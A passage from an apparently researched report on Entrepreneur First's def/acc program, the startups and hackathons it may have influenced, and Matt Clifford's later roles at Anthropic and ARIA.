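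Somebody probably hoped to run it again, since Microsoft invited people to register their interest in future cohorts by writing to James Richards at EF. But EnSpire Oxford's *Entrepreneur First*, a notice for EF's summer 2025 program in London, has the usual pitch about meeting co-founders and building a globally important company. In Entrepreneurs First's *AI Security Hackathon*, the page for an event that September, the organizers put def/acc in the past tense, as something Clifford "ran". (They also called him EF's chief executive, a job he had left almost two years earlier, so the page isn't a careful record.)

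One likely reason EF did not repeat the program is that Clifford had less time. In 2024 the government asked him to write a national plan for AI, and in January 2025, when the cohort was probably in its second half, he became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Nugent reports in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI* that he left that post at the end of July for family reasons. While he was working in Downing Street, EF would have found it hard to repeat a program that promised every team his personal advice.

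### Which companies might have come from it?

The program offered its teams a chance to pitch at an EF demo day. Eleven companies presented at the first one after the cohort, and none looks much like an answer to Clifford's five problems. They include companies making software for fruit growers, a tool for creating royalty-free music and AI agents that handle insurance claims. Orbit, which was developing a cheap brain wearable as an "interface to emotions", might have appealed to Buterin because of his interest in brain-computer interfaces, but the connection is weak.

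Entrepreneur First's April 2025 list is more promising. It includes three companies with security or defense products: HelmGuard AI, Parakeet Security and Mutable Tactics. The timing is also about right, since teams from the cohort would have been ready for investors by spring. But EF didn't say which program each company came from, and it was also funding teams from its other programs.

HelmGuard seems to fit the program's theme well. Entrepreneur First dates it to 2024. One founder, John Daley, had spent eight years as an executive at the data company Palantir, and the other, Jack Miller, had researched AI security. In April 2025 they were offering cybersecurity tailored to a customer's staff and AI systems, and were running pilots at financial firms. By September 2026, when the company raised $7.3 million, its main business was risk and compliance. Its AI agents examine a company's systems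 directly, whereas compliance teams have traditionally relied on questionnaires and manual reviews, according to Tech.eu's *HelmGuard raises $7.3M to move compliance beyond paperwork* (2026). This could still prevent attacks, for instance by showing a bank that a supplier's security is poor. If HelmGuard did come from the def/acc cohort, though, it would be a fair example of a company moving away from its original problem because of what customers would pay for.

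Parakeet Security makes what EF called a security layer for voice AI, and EF said the company had six pilots and nine design partnerships within a few months. The product is defensive in the ordinary sense, since a criminal who can fool a bank's voice agent may be able to get into a customer's account. But a founder who had never heard of def/acc could easily have the same idea.

It is harder to tell whether Mutable Tactics came out of the program. Defence Online (2026) dates its founding to August 2024, shortly before the last date for joining the cohort. It could still have joined, since the program was open to a few existing teams, but it could equally have come out of an EF program earlier that year.

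The company also shows how quickly a defensive product can become dual-use. Its co-founder Munoz de Cote describes an early-warning system that uses movable cameras to spot drones. The company was working with Ukrainian manufacturers to connect the system to hardware that could stop the drones. EF reported that the team beat 75 others in a Danish-Ukrainian counter-drone competition. By March 2026, the company was developing software to help mixed fleets of unmanned vehicles make decisions, which can be used for attack as well as defense. That month it announced $2.1 million from investors including the UK's National Security Strategic Investment Fund.

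### Asymmetric Security, an EF company with a defensive aim

No named company has a documented tie to the def/acc cohort. The best available illustration is Asymmetric Security, an EF company with a plainly defensive purpose. EF dates the company to 2025, so its founders could have met in the autumn 2024 cohort or in a later program.

Its founders had more experience than EF's typical recruit. Alexis Carlier co-founded GovAI, a think tank on AI policy, and led AI security programs at RAND. Zainab Ali Majid spent more than five years at the cybersecurity firm Stroz Friedberg, where she led investigations for large companies. One of them knew the threat from the policy side and the other knew what a victim needs on the morning after an attack, which is the sort of pairing EF hopes for. (Jason Matheny of RAND was one of the program's advisers, but that is no evidence that Carlier joined the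 cohort.)

Asymmetric investigates cyberattacks after they happen. EF's description focuses on business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a work email account, often to get someone to pay a false invoice. The victim then needs to know how the intruder got in, what they read and whether the intruder can return. Asymmetric's software collects evidence from email, login and cloud systems, works out what the attacker did and recommends a response. Arghire reports in *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding* that human responders decide the difficult cases.

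EF advertises these investigations at half the price other firms charge, which could matter a good deal if true. Suppose a small firm loses $30,000 to a false invoice. It might pay $20,000 for an investigation, but it would probably skip one that cost $40,000, which may leave the intruder a way back in.

Carlier's stated aim is that of def/acc, though he doesn't use the name. He said the company exists to make AI "an overwhelming advantage for defenders", and he counts the theft of AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, among the most serious security risks facing the West. The current product, which deals with email fraud, is still some way from that aim. Email fraud is common and expensive, but it isn't a threat on the scale of a pandemic, and investigating ransomware and attacks by foreign states is a long-term plan. Asymmetric raised $4.2 million in January 2026 to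 hire more engineers and incident responders.

A tool for investigating attacks is fairly hard to use as a weapon. But the company builds realistic training environments from real attacks to improve its AI, and similar environments could help someone train an AI to attack.

### How the term spread

The name def/acc is easier to trace than the companies are. On 6 September 2025, EF and BlueDot Impact, an organization that trains people to work on AI safety, hosted the AI security hackathon at which Clifford spoke. The hackathon began when James Richards, Prince's mentor at EF, told Prince to do something ambitious in his last two weeks. Microsoft had named Richards as the contact for future def/acc cohorts.

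Prince and Josh organized the hackathon without EF's explicit permission and asked for forgiveness afterwards, and BlueDot provided most of the money. The event is therefore weak evidence that EF as a company was still pursuing the theme, though Clifford was interested enough to give up a Saturday morning for it.

More than 160 people registered for about 30 places. A dozen teams then had twelve hours to build something that contributed to AI safety or security and could grow fast and large enough to satisfy venture capital investors. The organizers' suggestions included a detector for AI-generated voice fraud and a sandbox to limit what an AI agent can do on a computer.

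Prince and Josh reported that two people applied to EF immediately afterwards, hoping to start AI security companies. One of the winners was going to start a work trial at Workshop Labs, an AI safety startup that sponsored the event, and at least one person was still working on SecureMCP, the project that came second. That is a decent result from one Saturday for an investor in individuals, though applying to EF is only an early step towards starting a company.

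The interns also wrote that they would run another hackathon on 22 November. That weekend, BlueDot and Apart Research, an AI safety research organization, held def/acc hackathons in several cities. If these hackathons grew out of the September event, as the date and BlueDot's involvement suggest, the organizers may have picked up the term from Clifford's talk or from the interns. They may also have found the launch post on their own.

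Somebody had certainly read Clifford's definition, which opens by saying that def/acc "is about building technology to protect us from the biggest threats". *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon*, a page from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, repeats those words and follows them with his examples of pandemics, cybercrime and powerful AI. Trajectory Labs' page of the same title, for the Toronto site, is aimed at people who think strengthening the shield is as important as blunting the spear. Neither page mentions Clifford or EF, so a participant could have spent the weekend on def/acc without learning where the term came from.

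Turnout varied a lot. The *def/acc hackathon* page for San Francisco shows 156 attendees, while Toronto had 26 and Montréal 5. The organizers had advertised more than 1,000 participants worldwide, including people online. (The prize money was $10,000 or $20,000, depending on which city's page one reads.)

The meaning of the term also changed. The organizers of the *def/acc hackathon* in London suggested pandemic detection and cybersecurity projects, as Clifford might have, but they also suggested ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their overseers, and to measure and change the values that such systems pursue. Buterin's defenses had largely left out this work on AI's own aims. Including it makes def/acc a more complete response to powerful AI but a less distinctive one, since much of it is existing AI safety research under another name.

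Founding a company also became optional. The most promising teams could win a trip to London for BlueDot's incubator week in December. BlueDot Impact says in *Incubator Week* that a nonprofit is in many cases the best fit for AI safety work. It is open to companies in the rare cases where the incentives to do good and to grow a business align well. Clifford's program had started from the opposite assumption, so BlueDot adopted his term but not his view of how to put it into practice.

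### Where Clifford went

Clifford no longer has an executive job at EF. According to de la Maza in *Matt Clifford Steps Down from EF Executive Role*, news came in April 2026 that he was becoming non-executive chair and would work for the company one day a week, partly with its most promising AI ventures. That makes another program under his personal direction unlikely.

In September Clifford joined Anthropic, which Jack Clark, one of the def/acc program's advisers, had co-founded. He leads the company's work with governments outside North America, as part of a policy and global affairs team of 70, The Stack reported. Announcing the move, he wrote that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that people everywhere want real agency over how their societies use it. This is closer to Buterin's worry about concentrated power than most of what Clifford wrote about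 def/acc, though he was writing as a new executive of a leading AI company.

The criticism that followed was about ARIA, the public research funder, which he had planned to keep chairing. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to the AI minister on 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She objected that ARIA spends public money on research, much of which involves AI. She did not mention def/acc.

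The science minister replied that officials had learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and had already agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford was to recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and rules were meant to stop the company from gaining an advantage through what he learned at ARIA.

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, four days after his new job was publicly announced, and said he didn't want the job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, and Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, observed that the facts could support either account. Onwurah called the decision right but said important questions remained, according to Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. At the government's request, Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while it looked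 for a successor, on terms that barred any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic during those two months.
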